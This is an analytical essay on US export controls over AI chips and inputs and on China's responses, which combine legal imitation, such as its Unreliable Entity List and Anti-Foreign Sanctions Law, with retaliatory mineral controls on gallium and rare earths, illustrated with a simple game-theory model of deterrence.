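# How rival states imitate and retaliate against restrictions on AI inputs

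## AI inputs, export controls and mutual dependence

Export controls on AI inputs are government rules that require a licence to export the things people need to build and run artificial intelligence. The United States has used them against China since the late 2010s, at first against single companies and from October 2022 against a whole class of chips. China has responded partly by writing laws that resemble the American ones and partly by withholding minerals that foreign factories need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administer most of these measures.

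AI inputs are chips, the equipment that makes chips, minerals, computing power, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and skilled people. Governments have mostly targeted the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of electricity; governments can deny buyers advanced chips; and officials can measure a chip's operations per second. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to count or to stop at a border.

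### Who controls each input

AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits AI because its core work is multiplying matrices. The American firm Nvidia dominates the GPU market. It designs its chips and has other companies make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs production processes tailored to Nvidia's designs.

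Behind that pair of firms stands a long chain of suppliers. The trade press report Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives these shares of the world total for chips of every kind:

| Stage | United States | China | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 51% | 6% | EU 10% |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 68% | 3% | EU 25% |
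| Chipmaking equipment | 47% | not reported | Japan 26%, EU 18% |
| Fabrication | 10% | 24% | Taiwan 18%, Japan 17%, South Korea 17% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 3% | 30% | Taiwan 28% |

Totals like these make the supply chain look more evenly spread than it is. Taiwan's 18% share of fabrication counts AI chips together with the cheap chips in cars and washing machines. TSMC alone took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and the research site MacroPolo puts its share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. AI chips also need a special fast memory that only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce.

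A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off, and chipmaking equipment has several. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The silicon first needs a light-sensitive coating, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sell 96% of the tools that handle it, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. American firms have 91% of the market for one important type of tool for laying down thin films and 96% of the market for design software. The table gives a lower figure for design because it also counts licensed circuit designs, where Britain's Arm is strong.

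Lin's figures date from around 2021, and some are probably out of date. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, which uses 2024 data, shows Chinese toolmakers gaining share since 2019 in polishing, etching and film deposition. Lithography is still the step where China has made little progress.

The positions are reversed for minerals. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Gallium compounds are used in chips for telecommunications, defence and high-performance computers. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. China also leads in rare earths, a family of metals needed for strong magnets. The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top supplier's share of rare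 earth refining at 85% in 2025, down from over 90% two years earlier.

Geology explains little of this concentration in supply. Gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which many countries have. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium in the 2010s. Restarting would take money and time. The IEA estimates that building a refining project outside the dominant supplier country adds between 20% and more than 150% to its cost.

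### How an export control works

BIS keeps a list of export-controlled items, describes each by its technical properties, and gives each entry a number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters must classify their own products against these entries. For a chip, this means calculating its "total processing performance", roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000.

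Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on its destination as well as its classification. If it needs one, the exporter applies to BIS, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that country. For advanced chips bound for China, the policy used to be a presumption of denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that on 15 January 2026 BIS switched to case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200. The chips stayed on the control list and still needed licences, but the change made a large practical difference to Chinese buyers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent loosening of the American rules cut the performance gap those rules create from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

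The exporter also has to say who will use the chips and for what. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the requirements for an H200-class chip. The exporter must confirm that no military or weapons user will receive the goods, and show that the computing power it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and name the intended remote users in certain countries, since people can rent time on a chip from elsewhere.

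Ansari is sceptical that BIS can rely heavily on such a file. The controls depend on somebody being able to check a chip's use after the sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power elsewhere, but they don't provide the means to do any of this. Penalties back up the controls. The Compute Law Blog, a site on chip regulation, gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation and mentions recent enforcement actions running to hundreds of millions of dollars.

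Besides controlling an item, a government can control sales to a named firm or for a particular end use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and a supplier needs a licence to send them controlled items, including many that other firms in the same country can buy without one. China has since built its own lists. Under an end-use control, an item that normally needs no licence for a given country requires one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for a forbidden purpose. Each approach has a weakness. Engineers can design a chip to fall just under a technical threshold, a listed firm can buy through an affiliate, and an end-use rule applies only if the exporter knows, or ought to know, what the customer plans to do. BIS therefore combines the approaches. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 BIS has required a licence for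 advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, even if they are shipped to a subsidiary elsewhere.

The US Congress renewed the legal basis for export controls in 2018, and the first Trump administration used controls against two Chinese telecommunications firms, ZTE and then Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended restrictions from individual firms to China as a whole, covering advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it adjusted the chip thresholds and added measures against circumvention (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule,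 and in January 2026 it made H200 sales to China possible. It later tightened controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule covers chips in data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Weaponised interdependence

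Much of the writing on why one country's licensing office has such reach starts from a paper by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that global business tends to organise itself into networks with a few very well-connected hubs. Newcomers attach themselves to whoever already has the most connections, the hubs learn faster because more passes through them, and eventually leaving becomes too expensive for any single firm. Nobody designs these networks as weapons, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it as one, either by gathering information from what flows through it (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting a rival out (the "chokepoint effect").

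A state with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can compel the firms there to obey. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. Banks arrange international transfers through a messaging service, SWIFT, and the United States and its allies can both watch its traffic and exclude others from it, as long as they agree. The United States can gather information from internet traffic on its own, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. For chips, the 2018 statute gives Washington the power to exclude, and the licence file gives it some of the power to watch, because BIS learns who will be renting the machines even when it approves a sale.

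Minerals fit the theory less well. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and can be traded without a network, and they treat a buyer's dependence on a single seller as an older, separate source of power. Gallium resembles that older case, except that only 18% of American gallium metal imports in 2021–24 came directly from China, according to Schnebele. Canada and Germany together supplied 44%, but neither produces primary gallium, so their metal presumably began as Chinese metal or as scrap. An American buyer who looked only at bilateral trade would have thought the supply was well diversified.

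Each side holds something the other cannot quickly replace, but that does not make either safe, because a chokepoint lets its holder hurt others without filling the holder's own gaps. A country that controls design software may still lack gallium or the rare earths it needs, just as one that refines rare earths may be unable to print circuits. The value of the trade also does not show how exposed a country is. American imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the rare earth controls China announced in October 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

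A chokepoint might still protect its holder by deterring the other side from acting. This is close to the older liberal view of interdependence, which holds that coercion also hurts the state that tries it because both sides need the trade. Farrell and Newman object that in a network with one hub, the need is lopsided. Chips and minerals, however, are two networks with different hubs, and each state is strong in one and weak in the other. A threat to retaliate can then make a rival hesitate, but only if the rival expects to suffer before it finds another supplier. That delay differs from one input to the next and changes over time. The IEA projects that the top supplier's share of rare earth refining will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

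The American position is also weak because Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms own several of the narrowest stages of the supply chain. Washington must either get their governments to cooperate or extend its own law to goods made abroad. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, argues that such coalitions are unlikely to hold for long. In 1987, for example, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had acquired advanced quiet propellers, and investigators found that a Japanese and a Norwegian firm had sold Moscow the milling machinery. The controls probably did slow the Soviets down. In 1978 the US official in charge of them estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The study argues that China is harder to slow because its firms are much better than Soviet firms were at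 absorbing the technology they obtain.

### Imitation and retaliation

A state targeted by a control can imitate it, which means adopting the same instrument because another state used it. It can also retaliate, which means harming the other state in response to the control, using any available instrument. Either can occur without the other, though people often conflate them.

The Netherlands and Japan followed the American chip controls with their own controls on advanced lithography machines. Neither country was responding to harm done to it, and the measures did not harm the United States, so this is imitation without retaliation. But the Biden administration negotiated with both governments to get those controls, so persuasion may explain them as much as the American example does.

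China's ban on gallium exports to the United States went the other way. It came in December 2024, a day after BIS had widened its chip controls, and China lifted it for one year in November 2025. A state that makes 99% of a metal needs no foreign model in order to stop selling it. (The ban also forbade resale to American buyers through third countries, and that clause does resemble American practice.)

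China's rare earth controls of October 2025 combined imitation and retaliation. They extended Chinese licensing to goods made abroad if the goods contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. US law also covers foreign-made goods based on their content or the technology used to make them. China announced the controls ten days after BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and later suspended the expanded licensing until November 2026. The similarity of the rules is evidence of imitation and the timing is evidence of retaliation, but either inference could be wrong even if the other is right.

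## Why a restricted state copies, retaliates or holds back

The form and timing of China's rare earth controls of October 2025 do not show why officials in Beijing imposed them. They may have wanted to deter the next American restriction, to act as they think a great power acts, to satisfy an audience at home, or to use a method that had already worked against Chinese firms. The motive affects what comes next, because a government that retaliates to deter its rival has a reason to stop when the rival stops, while one that imposes sanctions for prestige does not.

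### Law as a signal of resolve

China could punish foreign companies long before it had any sanctions laws. When South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, China shut supermarkets owned by the South Korean firm Lotte. In *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, the legal scholar Rao (2025) draws on interviews to argue that China legislated anyway because it uses the laws as signals.

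A signal in this sense is an act that reveals something a government's rivals can't observe directly, here its willingness to fight back. It convinces them only if the burden of carrying it out would have deterred a bluffer. In a shorter essay, *China’s Turn to National Security Lawfare* (2025), Rao compares how heavily three responses burden the government that uses them. Statements are almost no burden, and Rao notes that China relied on them when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Laws are a heavier burden because the state has to staff and run new procedures, companies have to comply, and the public comes to expect officials to carry out a threat once it is law. Ad hoc punishment of the Lotte kind is the heaviest burden because it disrupts commerce at once and frightens foreign investors. A government that depends on both nationalism and economic growth for its legitimacy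 would find laws, the middle option, attractive.

The laws fit this account. They contain almost identical clauses about retaliation, and they let officials decide, licence by licence, how much of a mineral leaves the country and where it goes. Customs data show rare earth exports to some countries recovering after an initial collapse. China also began cautiously, with a few minerals and with American defence firms that did little business there. Rao predicts that if foreign governments ignore the signal, China will have to act on its threats or lose credibility, and treats the October 2025 controls as a move in that direction.

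This discretion fits the theory poorly, though. A threat is more credible when it is hard to back out of, but a law that lets officials license as much or as little as they like commits them to very little. Companies also bear much of the cost of compliance, so the government bears less of the cost of signalling than the ranking suggests. The threat's credibility must then come mostly from public expectations. Chinese leaders may well fear looking weak, but that fear is hard to measure in a country without competitive elections.

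There is also little evidence of deterrence. China passed its main laws in 2020 and 2021, and the United States brought in its broad chip controls in October 2022 and kept adding to them. Rao's theory fits this outcome, since it predicts that China would follow through if its signal failed, but it would also have fit American restraint, which would have counted as success. Better evidence would be an American restriction that officials dropped or softened because of a Chinese law that China had not yet used. The American suspension of the 50% rule doesn't qualify, since it came after China had announced actual controls.

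Interviews can provide only limited evidence of motive. If the laws exist to build a reputation for resolve, anyone close to the Chinese government has a reason to tell a foreign researcher that the laws are a sign of resolve.

### Emulation and great-power status

Signalling explains why China would legislate, but not why its legislation so closely resembles American law. In *Sino-American Sanctions Convergence?*, Mitchell (2024) argues that China is emulating American practice more than countering it. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions. In *Economic Coercion in a Multipolar World*, Mitchell finds that the law closely follows parts of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions programmes.

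Mitchell suggests that a state may engage in "mimetic unilateralism", imposing sanctions on its own authority partly because great powers do so, and paying less attention to what any particular sanction achieves. The best example is the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library in California, which China sanctioned for hosting a meeting between Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen and the American politician Kevin McCarthy. The library had practically no money or business in China to lose. Mitchell calls many early uses of the law "more expressive than practical", but grants that others, such as those against Raytheon and the German think tank MERICS, could hurt.

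Rao would interpret the same facts differently. A cautious government that wanted to show it could impose sanctions, at little risk to itself, would also target organisations with nothing at stake in China. The early targets therefore don't show which of the two theories is right.

Similar wording doesn't prove that China copied American law, because any law for freezing foreigners' assets will need some of the same features. Mitchell argues that the convergence predates the 2021 law and places it in a longer history of Chinese boycotts and disguised trade restrictions. That history shows China becoming more like the United States in its use of economic pressure, but two countries with huge markets and many disputes might have developed similar practices independently. To establish imitation, we would want evidence that Chinese drafters worked from American texts.

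China still does much of its coercion informally, through customs delays and unannounced import bans, and a state can't gain much prestige from sanctions that it denies imposing. Status may explain the sanctions on a library better than it explains the 2025 controls on rare earths, which threatened costs to both sides that seem too large to accept for prestige alone.

### Experience as a target, and pressures at home

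A simpler reason for a state to copy an instrument is that the instrument hurt it. In 2018 the American export ban on ZTE forced the company to suspend its main operations, and Chinese officials almost certainly noticed how much damage such a ban could do. Tzinieris and Chauhan (2025), in *China's Arrival in the Great Sanctions Game*, count at least nine sanctions-related provisions that China wrote or revised after the trade war began that year, and find that much of the new legislation mirrors measures that Western states had used against China. They consider security threats, economic retaliation, prestige and domestic audiences as motives. They expect Beijing to keep using mostly informal pressure and to save the formal laws for selected targets.

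States may copy restrictions to seek status or because they have learned from them, but the two motives probably produce different copies. A government that learns from restrictions imposed on it should copy the parts that worked and drop the rest. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, finds that China sometimes mirrors American instruments and sometimes innovates on existing ones, which fits selective learning better than status-seeking. Kumar also traces the whole toolkit to the National Security Law of 2015, which came before the trade war and long before the chip controls, so American restrictions can't be the only cause.

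Domestic politics is part of the cause. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, Xi Jinping and the senior legislator Wang Chen have presented legal reform at home and abroad as necessary to China's modernisation. On this view, China would have written laws that apply abroad anyway, because Chinese companies and citizens had gone abroad and the party wanted to govern more through law.

Domestic institutions also affect which tools a government chooses. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that the United States favours export controls because the executive branch can impose them without much help from Congress, while China's system makes it easier to direct investment into its own chip industry. Governments therefore use similar instruments differently. They also think that commercial and political pressures at home discourage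 restrictions, because chipmakers want to keep their customers and governments want growth. These pressures give a restricted state a reason to hold back even when it has the legal powers and leverage to retaliate.

### A model of when retaliation deters

A small repeated game, in which two states deal with each other over many periods, shows when the prospect of retaliation should be enough. Suppose the first state is considering a restriction on the second. Restricting brings a one-time gain g, such as a setback for the rival's chip industry. The second state then retaliates, and the first loses c in every later period. The first state gives the next period a weight δ between 0 and 1, the one after that δ², and so on; a patient government has a δ close to 1. Its expected losses are δc + δ²c + δ³c and so on, which add up to δc/(1−δ). It holds back if

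g ≤ δc/(1−δ).

With the invented numbers g = 10 and c = 4, δ must be at least 10/14, or about 0.71. A less patient government, with a lower δ, will take the gain and accept the retaliation.

Now suppose that the first state starts finding other suppliers, so that the second state's leverage shrinks by 20% a period. Retaliation costs 4 in the first period, then 3.2, then 2.56. The condition becomes

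g ≤ δc/(1−0.8δ),

and δ must reach 10/12, or about 0.83. A government with δ = 0.8 would hold back in the first case, where it expects to lose 16. In the second case it expects to lose only about 8.9, so it goes ahead.

Diversification also limits what retaliation can deter. If leverage is permanent, a government's losses from retaliation grow without limit as it becomes more patient. With 20% erosion, they never exceed 20, even for a government that cares about the future as much as the present, so retaliation would not deter it from imposing a restriction worth 21.

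Deterrence can weaken before the first state restricts anything. At δ = 0.9, the deterrence condition holds at first, with an expected loss of about 12.9. If the first state then spends two periods building alternatives before imposing a restriction, the expected loss falls to about 8.2 and deterrence fails. The second state therefore has an incentive to use its leverage before losing it. But if its leverage is growing, because it is consolidating an industry that foreign factories increasingly need, it does better to wait.

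Both formulas assume that retaliation never ends, but in practice states make deals. With constant leverage and δ = 0.9, three periods of retaliation cause a loss of 9.8, and four cause a loss of 12.4. A government that expects a truce within three periods would therefore restrict. Each quick settlement makes this expectation more reasonable, even if both sides welcome the settlement.

The model also assumes that the second state will retaliate, even though this hurts its own exporters. *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* (Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis, 2025) finds no formal Chinese doctrine of economic deterrence, but it identifies five working elements. Two of these, making critical sectors more resilient and preparing the population to absorb shocks, make a threat to retaliate more believable because they help the state withstand the harm to itself.

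*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) uses a different model, in which a state starts coercive bargaining only if it expects to win a concession. It can win one only if the target would lose more from a breakdown than it would itself. A target can therefore protect itself without becoming self-sufficient. It can reduce its own loss to the level of the coercer's, or raise the coercer's loss by selling it something that is hard to replace.

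### Linked threats and early exits

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have the most developed formal theory of such coercion. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) is built on the same logic as the repeated game. A firm weighs a one-off gain from cheating a supplier against the discounted value of the future business it would lose. The paper adds the joint threat, in which several suppliers cut a firm off if it cheats any one of them.

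Suppose a firm buys two inputs that partly substitute for each other, and its future business is worth 12 with both inputs and 10 with either alone. If it cheats one supplier, it loses 2 when each supplier punishes only offences against itself, but 12 when the suppliers act together. The firm may benefit from this joint threat, because suppliers can trust it with larger orders. A "hegemon", meaning a state able to coordinate such threats, can then demand something in return, up to the point where the firm would rather walk away. Clayton and colleagues show that the hegemon never does better by leaving out a relationship it could have added to the threat. Their example is a state that can block both chips and access to dollar payments.

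The hegemon's demands can concern goods other than those it threatens to withhold. Maggiori (2026) applies the theory to the Dutch lithography firm ASML in *Geoeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk. Washington asks ASML to stop certain sales to China and threatens to use the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. ASML should comply if the lost Chinese sales would cost it less than the threatened rule.

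Washington could also have gone to the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines when a hegemon does better to target a government than individual firms. Firms are easier to coerce one by one because each considers only its own cost of giving in, not how its compliance weakens the position of the others. A government weighs the whole cost, which makes it harder to coerce, but it can also change the behaviour of firms that the hegemon has no direct hold over. The choice of target therefore depends partly on where the hegemon has leverage, which is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from it.

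In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), governments anticipate a hegemon's threats and can subsidise a domestic alternative or limit use of the hegemon's product before any threat is made. They have a strong incentive to do so, because the hegemon can demand concessions until a target is barely better off complying than refusing. The target can keep more only by making refusal less harmful. In the simplest version of the model, where countries choose between a global payment system and their own, every country leaves the global system and ends up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. Each departure makes the shared system less useful to the remaining countries, which gives them a reason to leave too.

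The hegemon can keep more of its power by credibly promising to coerce less, because others then stay in its network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) sums up the response to coercion as "Coercion invites exit". This happened on a small scale in June 2026, when a US directive restricted access to frontier AI and users hedged and looked for other suppliers.

A target needs to replace only a small share of a controlled input to weaken a hegemon's power over it, according to Clayton and colleagues, because that power rises steeply as the hegemon nears full control. In Maggiori's simplified formula, the harm from a cut-off is proportional to −log(1−ω), where ω is the share of the target's spending on the input that the hegemon controls. Going from 45% to 55% control adds 0.2 to this number, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.1. If China's 99% share of primary gallium is used as ω, a fall to 90%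 would halve its power over that input.

Few AI inputs are this concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration on an index where a complete monopoly scores 10,000. Lithography scores 10,000 and gallium 9,804, but memory scores 4,174 and cloud computing about 1,410. Diversification should therefore weaken the threat fastest where it is now strongest, though that may still take a long time for a state that needs magnets. If the top supplier's share of rare earth refining falls from 85% to 70% by 2035, as the IEA projects, the same formula gives a loss of power of about 37% over ten years. At that rate, the 20% erosion in the repeated game would take about five years.

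The formula also includes the share of the target's spending that goes on the input and how easily the target can replace it. Gallium is a tiny expense, so the formula could make losing it look harmless unless the measure of substitutability captures how badly factories need it. The baseline estimate in Maggiori's slides uses a single measure of substitutability for all goods and non-financial services, so it is probably a better guide to China's overall power as a manufacturer than to the power it gets from any one mineral.

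There is some direct evidence that targets adapt. Maggiori and co-authors used language models to extract firms' reports of economic pressure from earnings calls and analyst reports. For export controls, firms in the countries imposing them mostly reported changes in prices, while firms in the targeted countries reported changes in investment and research. This is what one would expect from the theory, though such spending may achieve nothing.

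These models cover retaliation in less depth. In the main versions, a single hegemon makes threats and nobody threatens it back. An appendix to the *Framework* paper extends the analysis to rival hegemons, and Maggiori lists the subject among those needing more work. The *Framework* paper also assumes full information, so the players have nothing to signal and the model can't be used to test Rao's argument. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that the *Framework* paper takes the hegemon's ability to inflict lopsided damage as given, without explaining where in the trade network this ability comes from.

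### What Chinese strategists have argued

Chinese writers on sanctions started from an awkward position, because their government condemned unilateral sanctions while it was starting to use them. The Chinese word for sanction, *zhicai*, implies punishment for breaking a law. Many writers therefore objected to American sanctions as "economic coercion", and argued about whether such measures were illegal or merely illegitimate, according to Brookings' *Beijing’s sanctions dilemma*. They often cited the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which extended the American embargo on Cuba to foreign companies. Many concluded that Western sanctions are the real coercion, so China needs its own sanctions system to resist them, according to Machida (2025) in *Economic Coercion or Economic Sanction?*

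From the 2010s the discussion turned to how to impose sanctions. Many strategists learned from the United States to target particular people and companies, because this hurts the sanctioning state less than cutting off a whole country. China could use its market to make foreign firms lobby their own governments, a practice that commentators in Taiwan call "using business to pressure government". Some strategists also justified targeted sanctions as "corrective", which let them keep opposing comprehensive ones.

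Informal sanctions are deniable and easy to reverse, but the target may not understand what it is supposed to do. In 2012, a decade before the chip controls, Mei Xinyu of a Commerce Ministry research institute urged Beijing to set clearer aims and define its maximum response in its dispute with Japan over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. Song Guoyou, an expert on economic diplomacy, said the government was reluctant to admit to its sanctions because no laws authorised them. Both arguments support Rao's claim that law can make a threat clearer.

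Medeiros and Polk (2025) judge that informal pressure had decidedly mixed success in changing other countries' calculations, and note that it provoked some backlash. This gave the states using it reason to look for something better.

Wu (2024), in *Network Sanctions of United States*, analyses how Washington uses networks of finance, production and technology against China, Russia and Iran. Tang and Liu (2025), in *霸权护持与制裁之网* ("Maintaining hegemony and the web of sanctions"), argue that the United States imposes symbolic sanctions on states that challenge neither its norms nor its power, transactional sanctions on those that challenge one, and sanctions meant to wear down those that challenge both. A Chinese official who accepted this argument would see American restrictions as a consequence of China's rise and have little faith that threats or good behaviour could prevent them. The sensible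 response would be to make China less dependent.

*Sanctions and Economic Warfare* (2025), by Di Dongsheng, Ji Xianbai and Wei Zilong of Renmin University in Beijing, focuses more on using sanctions offensively. It argues that sanctions succeed when the initial shock exceeds the target's capacity to adjust, so a sudden, severe blow works better than gradual pressure. It says the sanctioning state should then reassure the target, restore normal trade and reward compliance, so that the target has less reason to diversify. The book argues that sanctions used this way can deepen a rival's dependence.

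In the repeated game, this advice means making c as large as possible at the start and then slowing its erosion. Its weak point is the reassurance, because a company that has just lost its magnet supply without warning knows that it could happen again. The theory of Clayton and colleagues implies that the company should prepare for another cutoff whatever the supplier promises. China's first moves also fit the advice poorly, since by Rao's account it introduced its mineral controls in stages. The book shows what some Chinese academics recommend, but the Ministry of Commerce may not share their view.

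### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. They do lead to somewhat different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Soon after foreign restrictions, with escalation if they continue | Clear conditions for retaliation | States considering further restrictions, and firms that can influence them |
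| Status | When the country's standing is in question | Close to American law even where the copied parts have little use | Prominent opponents, whether or not sanctions can hurt them |
| Learning | After an instrument has hurt Chinese firms | Keeps what worked and changes the rest | Places where China has similar leverage |
| Domestic politics | Follows legislative plans or public anger | Written with a Chinese audience in mind | Unpopular foreigners whose punishment costs few Chinese jobs |

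The calls for clearer rules in 2012 and the National Security Law of 2015 suggest that China had its own reasons to start building a legal framework. But the rare earth controls came soon after the 50% rule, which suggests retaliation. China may therefore have had different reasons for writing the laws and for using them, a distinction that scholars who ask why China "turned to" sanctions law tend to overlook.

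Official statements are the weakest evidence. Chinese officials present their sanctions as countermeasures to foreign interference, but they would do so under any of the four explanations, because the label sounds better and may help to justify the sanctions under international law. Mitchell adds that the wide range of targets makes the label less convincing. Drafting records would be much stronger evidence, especially if they showed which foreign provisions the drafters considered and why they rejected some.

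The best available evidence on targets is a set of 67 Chinese sanctions cases from 2019 to 2024, which The Diplomat's *China's Post-2018 Economic Statecraft* describes. China tended to use formal sanctions when the United States and its allies challenged it over Hong Kong, Xinjiang or Taiwan, and informal pressure against other economies. The article's explanation is that formal sanctions show resolve to Washington but would damage China's image elsewhere, because it has long opposed unilateral sanctions. This supports signalling over status as a motive, since a state gains little standing from a practice it hides from most of the world. However, the formal sanctions were also limited in intensity, as one would expect from Mitchell's account. A better test would be a country that restricts Chinese technology firms and has almost no trade with China. Formal sanctions would do very little to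 deter it, so if Beijing imposed them anyway, the more likely reason would be prestige or domestic politics.

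## How China built counterparts to American blacklists and sanctions

Without drafting records, the best way to judge how much China borrowed is to compare its laws with the American ones and check whether China, or many other countries, already had similar rules.

### Two answers to the Entity List

Two weeks after the US put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced a planned Unreliable Entity List. In *China's New Economic Weapons*, Medeiros and Polk (2025) treat Huawei's listing as the direct cause. Washington had cut Huawei off from its suppliers, and Chinese officials had no legal means of doing the equivalent to an American company. Less than a day after the announcement, state media reported an investigation into the American courier FedEx, which had allegedly sent Huawei parcels bound for China to the United States. FedEx was never put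 on the list, probably because the list was not yet in operation. MOFCOM published no rules for it until September 2020 and named no company until February 2023.

The rules give two grounds for listing a foreign company: endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, and breaching "normal market transaction principles" by stopping normal dealings with a Chinese firm or discriminating against one. The second ground, which America's Entity List lacks, lets China list a company for a boycott that the company's own government ordered. In September 2024 MOFCOM began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for removing Xinjiang cotton from its supply chain to comply with an American law on forced labour. MOFCOM listed PVH in February 2025.

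The penalties differ too. An American listing restricts what a company can receive, while a Chinese one can also stop the company from selling to China or investing there, keep its managers out of the country and impose fines. *China's Foreign-related Rule of Law* (Pieke, Sprick and Ahl, 2026) describes the Chinese list as tailored after the American one. That fits its name and origin, but in practice the list works more like expulsion from a market than like an export control. This difference suits China, which in 2019 had more leverage as a customer than as a supplier of technology.

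China later created a closer match in its control list of foreign buyers. The Export Control Law of 2020 provides for the list, and regulations of October 2024 set out how it works for dual-use items, which Chinese exporters may not send to anyone listed. MOFCOM added fifteen American defence firms in March 2025, sixteen more American entities in April, and eight Taiwanese companies in July. Pieke and colleagues identify the Taiwanese companies as the first targets outside the United States. O'Brien (2022), in *Legalizing China's Economic Coercion Toolkit*, finds that the 2020 law resembles American export control in judging a sale by its end use, end user and destination. Unlike the United States, China does not inspect buyers' premises abroad, although its law would allow it to.

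The resemblance between Chinese and American export controls is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. China set up export controls in the early 1990s to support its commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons, and extended them in the 2000s to equipment and materials for other weapons. The 2020 law combined these rules. Other countries also judge exports by end use and end user, and Japan has published a list of suspect foreign buyers since 2002. But China seems to have followed the United States in using such a list in a technology dispute, against companies that pose no particular risk of spreading weapons.

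### Sanctions first, law afterwards

The main American instrument of financial sanctions is a list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). People on it usually can't enter the United States, use property under American jurisdiction or deal with Americans. By April 2022 the list ran to 1,746 pages. Many of the programmes behind it rest on a president declaring a foreign threat to be a national emergency, and O'Brien counted at least 36 such emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1979. OFAC tends to claim jurisdiction over any payment in dollars, wherever the two parties are, because the two main systems for settling dollar payments between banks are in New York.

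In the first half of 2021, China sanctioned at least 61 people and ten organisations from the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada in retaliation for Western sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Medeiros and Polk say that China had no legal basis for its sanctions, and that its legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in June 2021 mainly to supply one. The legislature was in such a hurry that it announced the bill's second review without having announced a first.

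The penalties closely match OFAC's, but the Chinese law is triggered by something a foreign government has done to China. It lists four conditions: breaking international law, containing or suppressing China, discriminating against Chinese citizens or organisations, and interfering in China's internal affairs. According to an analysis on the legal website Conflict of Laws, the law does not specify whether all four must hold, but they probably need not, since its purpose was to widen the government's powers. Once the law is triggered, officials can sanction anyone who helped to draft, decide on or carry out the foreign measure, as well as relatives and senior managers.

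The law also lets Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone who harms them by applying foreign sanctions. In late 2024 a Chinese shipyard under foreign sanctions used this provision in the Nanjing Maritime Court because a foreign customer could no longer deal with it. The court issued a temporary order and then mediated an agreement that let the two keep working together. Medeiros and Polk expect Chinese technology firms to eventually sue American companies for complying with export controls. A chip supplier with offices in both countries could then be fined by the United States for making a sale or sued for damages in China for refusing to make it.

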